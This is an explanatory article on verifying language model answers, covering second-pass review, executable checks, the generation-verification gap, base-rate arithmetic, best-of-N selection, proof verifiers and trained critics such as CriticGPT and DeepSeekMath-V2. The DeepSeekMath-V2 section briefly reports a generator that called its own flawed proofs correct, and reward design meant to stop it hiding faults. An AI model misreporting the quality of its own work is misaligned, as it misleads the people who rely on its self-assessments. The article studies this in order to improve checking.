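# Checking language model answers with a second review pass and external tools

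## What it means to check a model's answer

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. Developers and users therefore often check an answer before using it. A person reads it over, the same model or another one reviews it, or a program recomputes its figures, runs its code or checks its proof. Some systems start checking while the model is still writing. Every method catches some errors and misses others, and some also turn right answers into wrong ones.

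The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the draft is that answer before any check has changed it. A checker is any model, program or person that judges a draft. A reviewer is a language model that judges a draft by reading it. A second pass is a review of a complete draft, together with any revision that follows.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

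P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Basic generation never deletes text, so a wrong figure becomes part of the input for every later token. The model can still write a correction later. Many current models write long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and corrections often appear there.

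Long answers would often fail even if every step carried the same small risk of error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently and with no repairs, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the success rate falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Half of all attempts would therefore fail within about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and within about 693 steps at 99.9%.

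In practice p does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked for a running total as new words arrived, a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier replies. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the number of errors in the record increased. This drop was in addition to the one caused by a long but correct record. Larger models were no less susceptible, but recent models that write a reasoning trace were not affected.

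An early mistake can also lead a model to make false claims that it would otherwise identify as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected cases in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both models are old now, but the finding is still a good argument for a second pass because it shows that some errors occur because the model writes its answer before its justification, not because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

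Reasoning traces offer less protection against errors within the trace itself. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, removed the statement of the final answer, changed the answer's value by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared, and had the model continue from there. One small reasoning model's accuracy was 94.8% after an unaltered opening and 28.5% after an altered one. For another, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The test was harsh because the altered opening was a nearly complete solution, not an ordinary first step.

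On easier tasks, an error planted in a model's reasoning usually doesn't make the final answer wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, removed the steps after it and made the model continue from there. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on exam questions across many subjects and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The task's difficulty for the model explained far more of the variation than the kind of corruption did.

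### Three choices in any check

Suppose a model is given this problem. A tank holding 480 litres drains at 12 litres a minute for 25 minutes, and a pump then refills it at 8 litres a minute. How long does refilling take? The tank loses 12 × 25 = 300 litres, so refilling takes 300 ÷ 8 = 37.5 minutes. The model writes two drafts. Draft A miscalculates 12 × 25 as 320 and answers 40 minutes. Draft B has correct arithmetic but wrongly assumes that the draining emptied the tank, so it divides 480 by 8 and answers 60 minutes.

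A check can rely on reading the answer, or it can be an executable check, which runs something such as a calculation, a program, a unit test or a proof checker. Recomputing every result with a calculator catches the error in Draft A but passes Draft B, because 480 ÷ 8 is 60 and the error lies in the choice of what to divide. A careful reader who goes back to the question can catch both errors, but a careless one can miss both and may object to a correct calculation.

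When to check is a separate decision. A check during generation could stop Draft A as soon as "12 × 25 = 320" appears, before the answer of 40 follows from it. Draft B contains no error until the assumption about the empty tank appears, and a checker that sees only the division may find nothing wrong. Waiting for the end lets the checker compare the whole argument with the question, but by then the generator has built on the error and used computation on the extra text. Liao and colleagues measured how much computation early checking can save. They sampled 64 openings per problem, scored them with a separate model trained to rate reasoning steps, and continued only the most promising. This cut computation by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy.

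The last decision is what to do when the check flags a draft. The system can reject the draft and give no answer, send it back for revision, choose another draft, or warn a person and take no further action. Revision keeps the faulty draft in the model's context, which can make the next attempt less accurate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions, told them to verify each one and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20% compared with a fresh start. On most tasks, it remained well below the fresh-start level even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be compared as tree diagrams, the new attempts were also closer in structure to the faulty draft than fresh attempts were.

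The size of the loss varied greatly, and the strongest models in these tests lost much less. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the score of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's score fell from 88.8% to 88.1%. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar weakness in seven open models. When they chose wrongly on a science test after seeing mistakes in the conversation, more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. For models with this weakness, starting over or choosing among independent drafts is safer than revising.

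### When judging is easier than producing

Checking by reading makes sense only if a reviewer can judge an answer better than the generator could write it. For some tasks, checking is clearly easier. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take many false starts, but checking a full grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to chains of deduction, because a writer must discover a whole chain that holds together, while a checker need only test whether the proposed links are valid. Something similar may hold where no exact test exists. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories and pick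 the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more often than not.

Researchers call the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a definition that others can measure. Let J(f) be the average score of answers from generator f, and let f[g] stand for the same answers after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted them. Then

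gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

The gap is positive when using the verifier's verdicts to filter answers raises their average quality. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had a verifier model score them, and discarded those with low scores. The gap was larger when the verifier was more capable and smaller when the generator was better, since a better generator's remaining errors are harder to spot.

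Their Sudoku result shows that a model can fail to check answers even when checking is easy in principle. On four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing from filtering their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles without filtering, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller models apparently could not even look for repeated numbers.

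For other tasks, judging an answer is no easier than producing it, even in principle. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A checker that tries 0 to 39 finds a prime every time, but 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. One counterexample refutes a general claim like this, but no number of successful trials can prove it. Unless the draft contains a proof, the checker has to find one, which repeats the generator's task.

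How hard an answer is to check also depends on how many right answers the question has. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that when a question has a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposal by comparing the two. When there are many right answers, being able to produce one does not guarantee being able to check another. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one an extra link, but deciding whether two large networks are the same one with its points relabelled can take far more work. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where hitting a large board is easier than tracing its exact edge.

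One study found that, on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, models were about as accurate at verifying answers as at answering the questions. But the scoring was strict, since a model earned credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. On a question with ten options, a model that judged each correctly 95% of the time, independently, would earn credit about 60% of the time. The direction of the errors may matter more to anyone relying on a reviewer. When leading models of 2025 judged free-form answers without an answer key, more than 80% of their mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers.

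### The gap for facts

A reviewer can check a calculation by redoing it, but it cannot use reasoning to work out facts such as last year's football scores. Song and colleagues therefore expected no gap on factual questions. They found almost none on a set of trivia questions, where filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested models on 150 invented facts, which no model could have seen before. One was that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each round of training, they asked the models open questions, which required them to produce the fact, and yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct.

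All eight models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a time, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but could not name it when asked. With more training the two abilities usually converged, although one of the smaller models never closed the gap. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the ability to produce answers collapsed while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old, so a model reviewing in that state would pass an outdated draft.

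Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data they could not control. They asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, expecting the training data to cover the prices most and the lottery numbers least. Where coverage was thin, the models could neither produce correct answers nor judge whether an answer was correct. With somewhat more coverage they could judge answers but not reliably produce them, and with ample coverage they could do both. For facts, then, the gap between judging and producing appears at intermediate levels of coverage, and extra reasoning effort did not close it.

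Basketball scores from around 2013 fall in that band. GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. It accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time. Such comparisons need care because random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time. The smallest GPT 5.4 model produced no correct answers and judged correctly 39% of the time. The gap between those two figures is wider than the largest model's, even though the smallest model judged less accurately than random guessing would.

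Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's trivia questions showed no gap because the models had already seen those facts often enough for the two abilities to converge. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, since even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% correctly. The method of measurement may also have contributed, because filtering can only pick from answers that the model has written. A fact that the model recognises but never produces therefore adds nothing to the gap as Song and colleagues define it. A reviewer that recognises a fact but can't produce it might rightly flag a draft but be unable to correct it.

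The basketball figures also illustrate the basic measures of a checker. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of real errors it flags, here 88%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts it flags, here 20%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of drafts that are correct before any check. If 100 of 200 drafts are correct, this checker flags 88 wrong drafts and 20 correct ones, so its precision is 81%. If 180 are correct, it flags about 18 wrong drafts and 36 correct ones, and its precision drops to 33%. Simple agreement with the truth is a poor substitute for these measures because, as Chandak and colleagues note, a checker that passes everything scores 70% when 70% of the drafts are correct.

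## When an imperfect check improves accuracy

A review is worth doing only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Like precision, accuracy after a review depends on the base rate of wrong answers.

### One review and one revision

Suppose a share p of a generator's drafts are correct. A reviewer reads each draft once and flags wrong drafts at the catch rate r and correct drafts at the false alarm rate f. The generator revises every flagged draft and leaves the others unchanged. Revising a wrong draft corrects it with probability s, and revising a correct draft makes it wrong with probability b.

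The review loses a share p·f·b of all drafts, because a loss requires a correct draft, a false alarm and a harmful revision. It gains a share (1−p)·r·s, because a gain requires a wrong draft, a flag and a successful repair. Accuracy afterwards is therefore

p − p·f·b + (1−p)·r·s

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 drafts with f = 0.1, b = 0.3, r = 0.6 and s = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular model.

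| | Base rate 80% | Base rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Correct drafts flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Correct drafts broken by revision | 240 | 285 |
| Wrong drafts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong drafts flagged | 1,200 | 300 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 600 | 150 |
| Correct answers after the review | 8,360 | 9,365 |

The same reviewer raises accuracy from 80% to 83.6% in one case and lowers it from 95% to 93.65% in the other. Gains and losses balance when p·f·b equals (1−p)·r·s, which gives a break-even base rate of

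r·s / (r·s + f·b)

Here that is 0.30/0.33, or about 91%. A developer whose generator is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 70% on hard ones should use this reviewer only on the hard ones.

Near the top of the range, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the reviewer in the example caught every error, the break-even point would rise only to about 94%, and the review would still lower accuracy at a base rate of 95%. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would raise the break-even point to just above 95%. Halving b, for instance by telling the generator to change nothing unless it can confirm the fault, would have the same effect.

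If the four rates stayed constant, repeated reviews would push accuracy towards the break-even point from either side. A generator that starts at 80% would rise to 83.6%, 86.0% and 87.6% over the first three reviews and level off near 91%. One that starts at 95% would fall towards the same level. Real rates do not stay constant, because the errors left after one round are the ones the reviewer missed or the generator could not repair.

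The rates also differ between generators. A better generator's remaining errors are harder to spot, so a reviewer's catch rate probably falls as the base rate rises. Reviews may therefore start to lower accuracy at a lower base rate than a calculation with fixed rates suggests. The repair rate s can also be low, especially for models that do worse when they can see a faulty draft.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

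A system that only accepts or rejects drafts cannot introduce errors into a correct one. If it rejects a correct draft, it either loses a good answer or uses more computation to generate another. The user mainly needs to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct.

The checker accepts a share p(1−f) of all drafts correctly and a share (1−p)(1−r) wrongly. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

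p(1−f) / [p(1−f) + (1−p)(1−r)]

Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 80% of all drafts are correct, about 97% of the drafts it accepts are correct. If only 2% are correct, that share falls to about 16%, because out of 10,000 drafts the checker accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 980 of the 9,800 wrong ones.

Accepting a draft multiplies the odds that it is correct by (1−f)/(1−r), where f is the false alarm rate and r is the share of errors the checker catches. For this checker the multiplier is 9, so odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. If only 2% of drafts are correct, a checker with the same false alarm rate would have to catch about 99.8% of errors for an accepted answer to be 90% likely to be correct.

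Base rates this low occur on hard problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 selected unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%. The benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so its scores do not depend on a reviewer's judgment.

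At low base rates, a strict checker can be useful even if it rejects many good answers. If a checker catches 99% of errors but also flags half of all correct drafts, an accepted answer is about 50% likely to be correct at a base rate of 2%, compared with 16% for the more lenient checker. The same strictness does harm if the system revises every flagged draft. At a base rate of 80%, with b and s as in the earlier example, accuracy would fall to 77.9%. How strict a checker should be therefore depends on what the system does with flagged drafts.

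### Two systems that screened proofs

Proofs of open problems are hard to review because most attempts fail and no answer key exists. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and includes a verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The team used the verifier because they had too few experts to read answers to all 700 problems.

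The run took place in December 2025 and returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and found that 13 correctly solved the intended problems. Four of the 13 appeared to be new, though two of those solved only part of a problem. The other nine matched solutions already in the literature.

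Human graders could grade 200 of the 212 answers, and they found 137 of those (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them interpreted the problem in a way Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 12 answers were too ambiguous to grade, sometimes because the problem was open-ended.

Thirteen in 700 is 1.9%, so the base rate was close to the 2% in the example above, unless many of the answers the verifier did not pass were good. Screening raised the share of meaningful solutions to 6.5% of the graded answers. Screening saved the specialists a great deal of reading, but the verifier's approval was still weak evidence that a problem had been solved. The study gives no grades for the other 488 problems, so the verifier's catch rate and false alarm rate cannot be calculated from it.

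Catching more faulty steps would not remove the 50 technically correct but irrelevant answers, because an argument can be sound at every step and still answer the wrong question. Aletheia had not received the database's conventions for technical terms, and some of the problem statements were faulty. On the Lean community (2026) chat forum, Joseph Myers commented that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether the results were interesting.

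Experts did not always agree either. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the first answer to one problem accepted it, and the fifth rejected it. They disagreed about a step that the model had justified only by citing "standard comparison theorems", and they could not resolve this through discussion. Calculating catch rates and false alarm rates requires classifying every draft as right or wrong, and it is not always clear which an informal proof is.

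QED, an open-source system for writing and checking proofs, had a much stricter verifier. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, tested it on 18 research projects that specialists had proposed and for which no full solution was known to them. The verifier works in two stages:

- The first stage compares the claim word for word with the original problem, looks up every cited theorem and checks that the parts of the argument together cover the whole claim.
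- The second stage goes through the proof step by step, but only if the proof has passed the first.

When the verifier used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists upheld all 17. This is good evidence that acceptance by QED is a sign that a proof is correct, but 17 cases are few. Even if the cases were independent, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. Several of the accepted proofs came from one project on fluid equations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 17 independent cases would provide.

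The study does not report any expert review of the 197 rejected proofs. If all of them were wrong, the verifier rejected no correct proofs, but if 17 were correct, it rejected half of the correct proofs it checked. False rejections matter less for QED than for a system that reviews each draft once, because its prover tries again after a rejection. These retries require more computation, and the five successful projects cost between about $50 and $1,000 each.

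The results from Aletheia and QED cannot be used to rank the two verifiers, because the problems and the models differed. QED's word-for-word comparison guards against one way of answering the wrong question, but it cannot detect a fault in the question itself. In a project that used a different model, QED solved the problem as written, and the specialists then realised that their conditions were too weak to rule out a degenerate solution. They tightened the conditions, and QED solved the corrected problem.

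Newer models still miss errors when they review research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory proof in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a checking system from Liu's own group, found one while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, so the system can search hard without passing on every false alarm. According to Liu, it also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

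### Choosing among many drafts

A system can also write several drafts and choose one. The simplest method is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no checker. If each draft is independently right 60% of the time, and every wrong draft gives the same wrong answer, a vote among five drafts is right 68% of the time. If each draft is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on hard questions. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as numbers, so it does not work directly for essays or programs.

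In best-of-N selection, the system writes N drafts, a checker scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A correct draft can win even if it is the only one. With independent drafts, the chance that at least one of the N is correct is

1 − (1−p)ᴺ

If each draft has a 20% chance of being right, ten drafts include a correct one 89% of the time. That is the highest accuracy best-of-N selection could reach with ten such drafts, and it would require a perfect checker.

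Another version keeps sampling until the checker accepts a draft. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, more sampling can only help. If it sometimes does, more sampling makes it more likely that some draft will pass, but on any one question, the accepted draft's probability of being right is still the one given by the formula for accepted answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this cap on short Python programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also converted them to whole numbers, but passed the ordinary tests because those contained only whole numbers.

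Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. With the same checker, no amount of sampling could close that gap. These models are now outdated, but the argument still applies.

Across many questions, extra sampling can lower the quality of the answers that pass the check. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a larger share of the programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They treated 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct draft, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. They assumed a checker that accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of wrong ones. The table is calculated from these figures, and each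 row covers the case where the checker has rejected every earlier draft.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that an accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, this system should stop after the second attempt, even if computation is free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct program in their experiments, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. At higher penalties it can be zero, meaning that the model should not attempt the task. The best number was much larger for some other models when the penalty was low, and the study did not determine why.

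### Getting finer scores from a reviewer

A reviewer that chooses among drafts needs to tell good drafts from slightly better ones. Language models often score drafts on a short scale such as 1 to 5, which produces many ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets finer scores from the same kind of model by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score.

Suppose a reviewer gives one draft a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives another draft 90% and 10%. If it simply writes down the most likely score, both drafts get a 4. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.4 and 4.1, so the first draft wins. The method uses 20 score levels and averages over repeated evaluations and several criteria. For C criteria, K repetitions and G levels, the score of a draft is

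R = (1/CK) × Σ p(v) × φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of score level v, φ(v) is its numerical value, and the sum runs over all levels, repetitions and criteria. For coding tasks the reviewer judges three things separately: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors.

The reviewer then picks the winner through a tournament. It first compares drafts around a random ring, so that each appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any preference for one position. The leaders of that round become reference drafts, and the reviewer compares each of the remaining drafts with them. With 20 drafts and three reference drafts, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

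Kwok and colleagues tested the parts on attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks for a model. They measured accuracy as how often the reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Increasing the number of score levels from one to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Additional evaluations helped less and less because repetition averages out random variation but not errors that the reviewer makes every time.

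Finer scoring can reduce ties, but it can turn some of them into confident mistakes. On one database task, an ordinary 1-to-5 reviewer compared a correct attempt with a failed one 100 times. It preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With 20 levels and averaged probabilities, the reviewer was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. That is still better than breaking the ordinary reviewer's ties at random, which would have given the right answer about 56 times in total.

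The method raised final success rates by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. In the table, "perfect choice" means the system always picks a successful attempt when there is one.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | One attempt | Chosen by the reviewer | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 1 from each of 3 models | 76.1% on average | 78.2% | 84.4% |

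On Terminal-Bench, the reviewer gained 3.4 of the 9 points available, even though it was an older and lighter model than the generator. On SWE-Bench Verified, it achieved about a quarter of the available gain. Comparing it with the average of the three generators overstates its benefit there, because the best generator alone scored 76.8%, only 1.4 points below the reviewer's choices. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

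These gains take a lot of computation. Comparing all ten pairs among five attempts, with three criteria and the eight repetitions used in the experiments, would take 240 reviewer calls per task, plus the computation needed to write the five attempts.

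## Models trained to criticise finished answers

A general-purpose model can review a draft when prompted, but developers can also train a model, called a critic, specifically to find faults. Training a critic requires a way to score its critiques, which is difficult because someone has to know what is wrong with each draft.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to solve this problem. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4 model to review short pieces of Python code written by ChatGPT. The critic receives a question and an answer. It responds with quotations from the code, each followed by a comment on what is wrong. Training had four stages:

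1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
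3. OpenAI trained a reward model, which predicts the overall rating that people would give a critique.
4. The critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic so that it wrote high-scoring critiques more often.

The planted bugs gave raters at least one fault they knew was real. Raters agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code performed much worse.

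After training, a search procedure controls how much the critic reports. It makes the critic begin a quotation, which commits it to another comment, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has 28 critiques. It then returns the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

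A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be most useful in practice.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the libraries involved. Preferences also depend on a critique's style and how many trivial complaints it contains, so these figures do not measure the share of bugs the critiques caught.

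CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. In another test, contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. They also caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than contractors working alone. They often deleted comments but added them less often, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

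OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may be because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

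CriticGPT worked on short snippets of code and could not look through a whole repository, which deployed code reviewers can now do. The bugs planted in that code also differed from the errors that models make naturally, and were harder for people to find.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a check on the critic's reasons

A critic can give the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this in a system that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They began by training a verifier, their term for a critic that also gives a score. Experts graded model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read each proof, listed its faults and predicted the grade. If the expert's grade was s and the prediction was s′, the reward was

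1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a flawed proof a 0, even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

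The second check raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change the accuracy of the predicted scores. Part of the measured gain may reflect adaptation to the meta-verifier's particular standards, since the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality scores.

The next stage trained the generator. Before this training, a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward therefore covered both the proof and the generator's assessment of it:

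0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score and the quality score. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming an accurate score comes with a perfect analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
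| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for repairing it. This encourages it to look for mistakes before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running many reviews of each new proof and having the meta-verifier check every review that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Because it treats a proof as correct when many reviews find no confirmed fault, a proof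 with an error that the verifier never detects can enter the training data labelled as correct.

For the hardest problems, the finished system starts with 64 proofs and reviews each 64 times. It revises the best ones to address the faults these reviews find, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 reviews. Human experts graded the proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. These results show that the whole system worked well, but they do not separate the verifier's contribution from that of better generation and a great deal of computation.

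### How many errors reviewers find in hard proofs

Measuring a reviewer directly requires proofs whose errors people have already marked. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error or lacked sufficient justification.

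The main score is balanced F1. If r is the catch rate and a is the share of correct steps that the reviewer accepts, then

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r)

On a 100-point scale, a reviewer that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. The score is low if either rate is low, so a reviewer cannot do well just by being lenient or strict.

| Reviewer | Balanced F1 on individual steps |
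|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 |

Weak reviewers scored badly because they accepted almost every step, right or wrong. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Models trained to score steps while an answer is being written also did poorly, and the best scored 60.3. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at naming the first wrong step, which was harder than judging each step.

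Raising the reasoning effort from low to high, which lets a model write more intermediate text before its verdict, increased gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort reviews by gpt-oss-20B hardly improved on a single review.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators judge their own solutions. For most problems, a model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two shares would be equal for a model that accepted every step. To exceed that, a model only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

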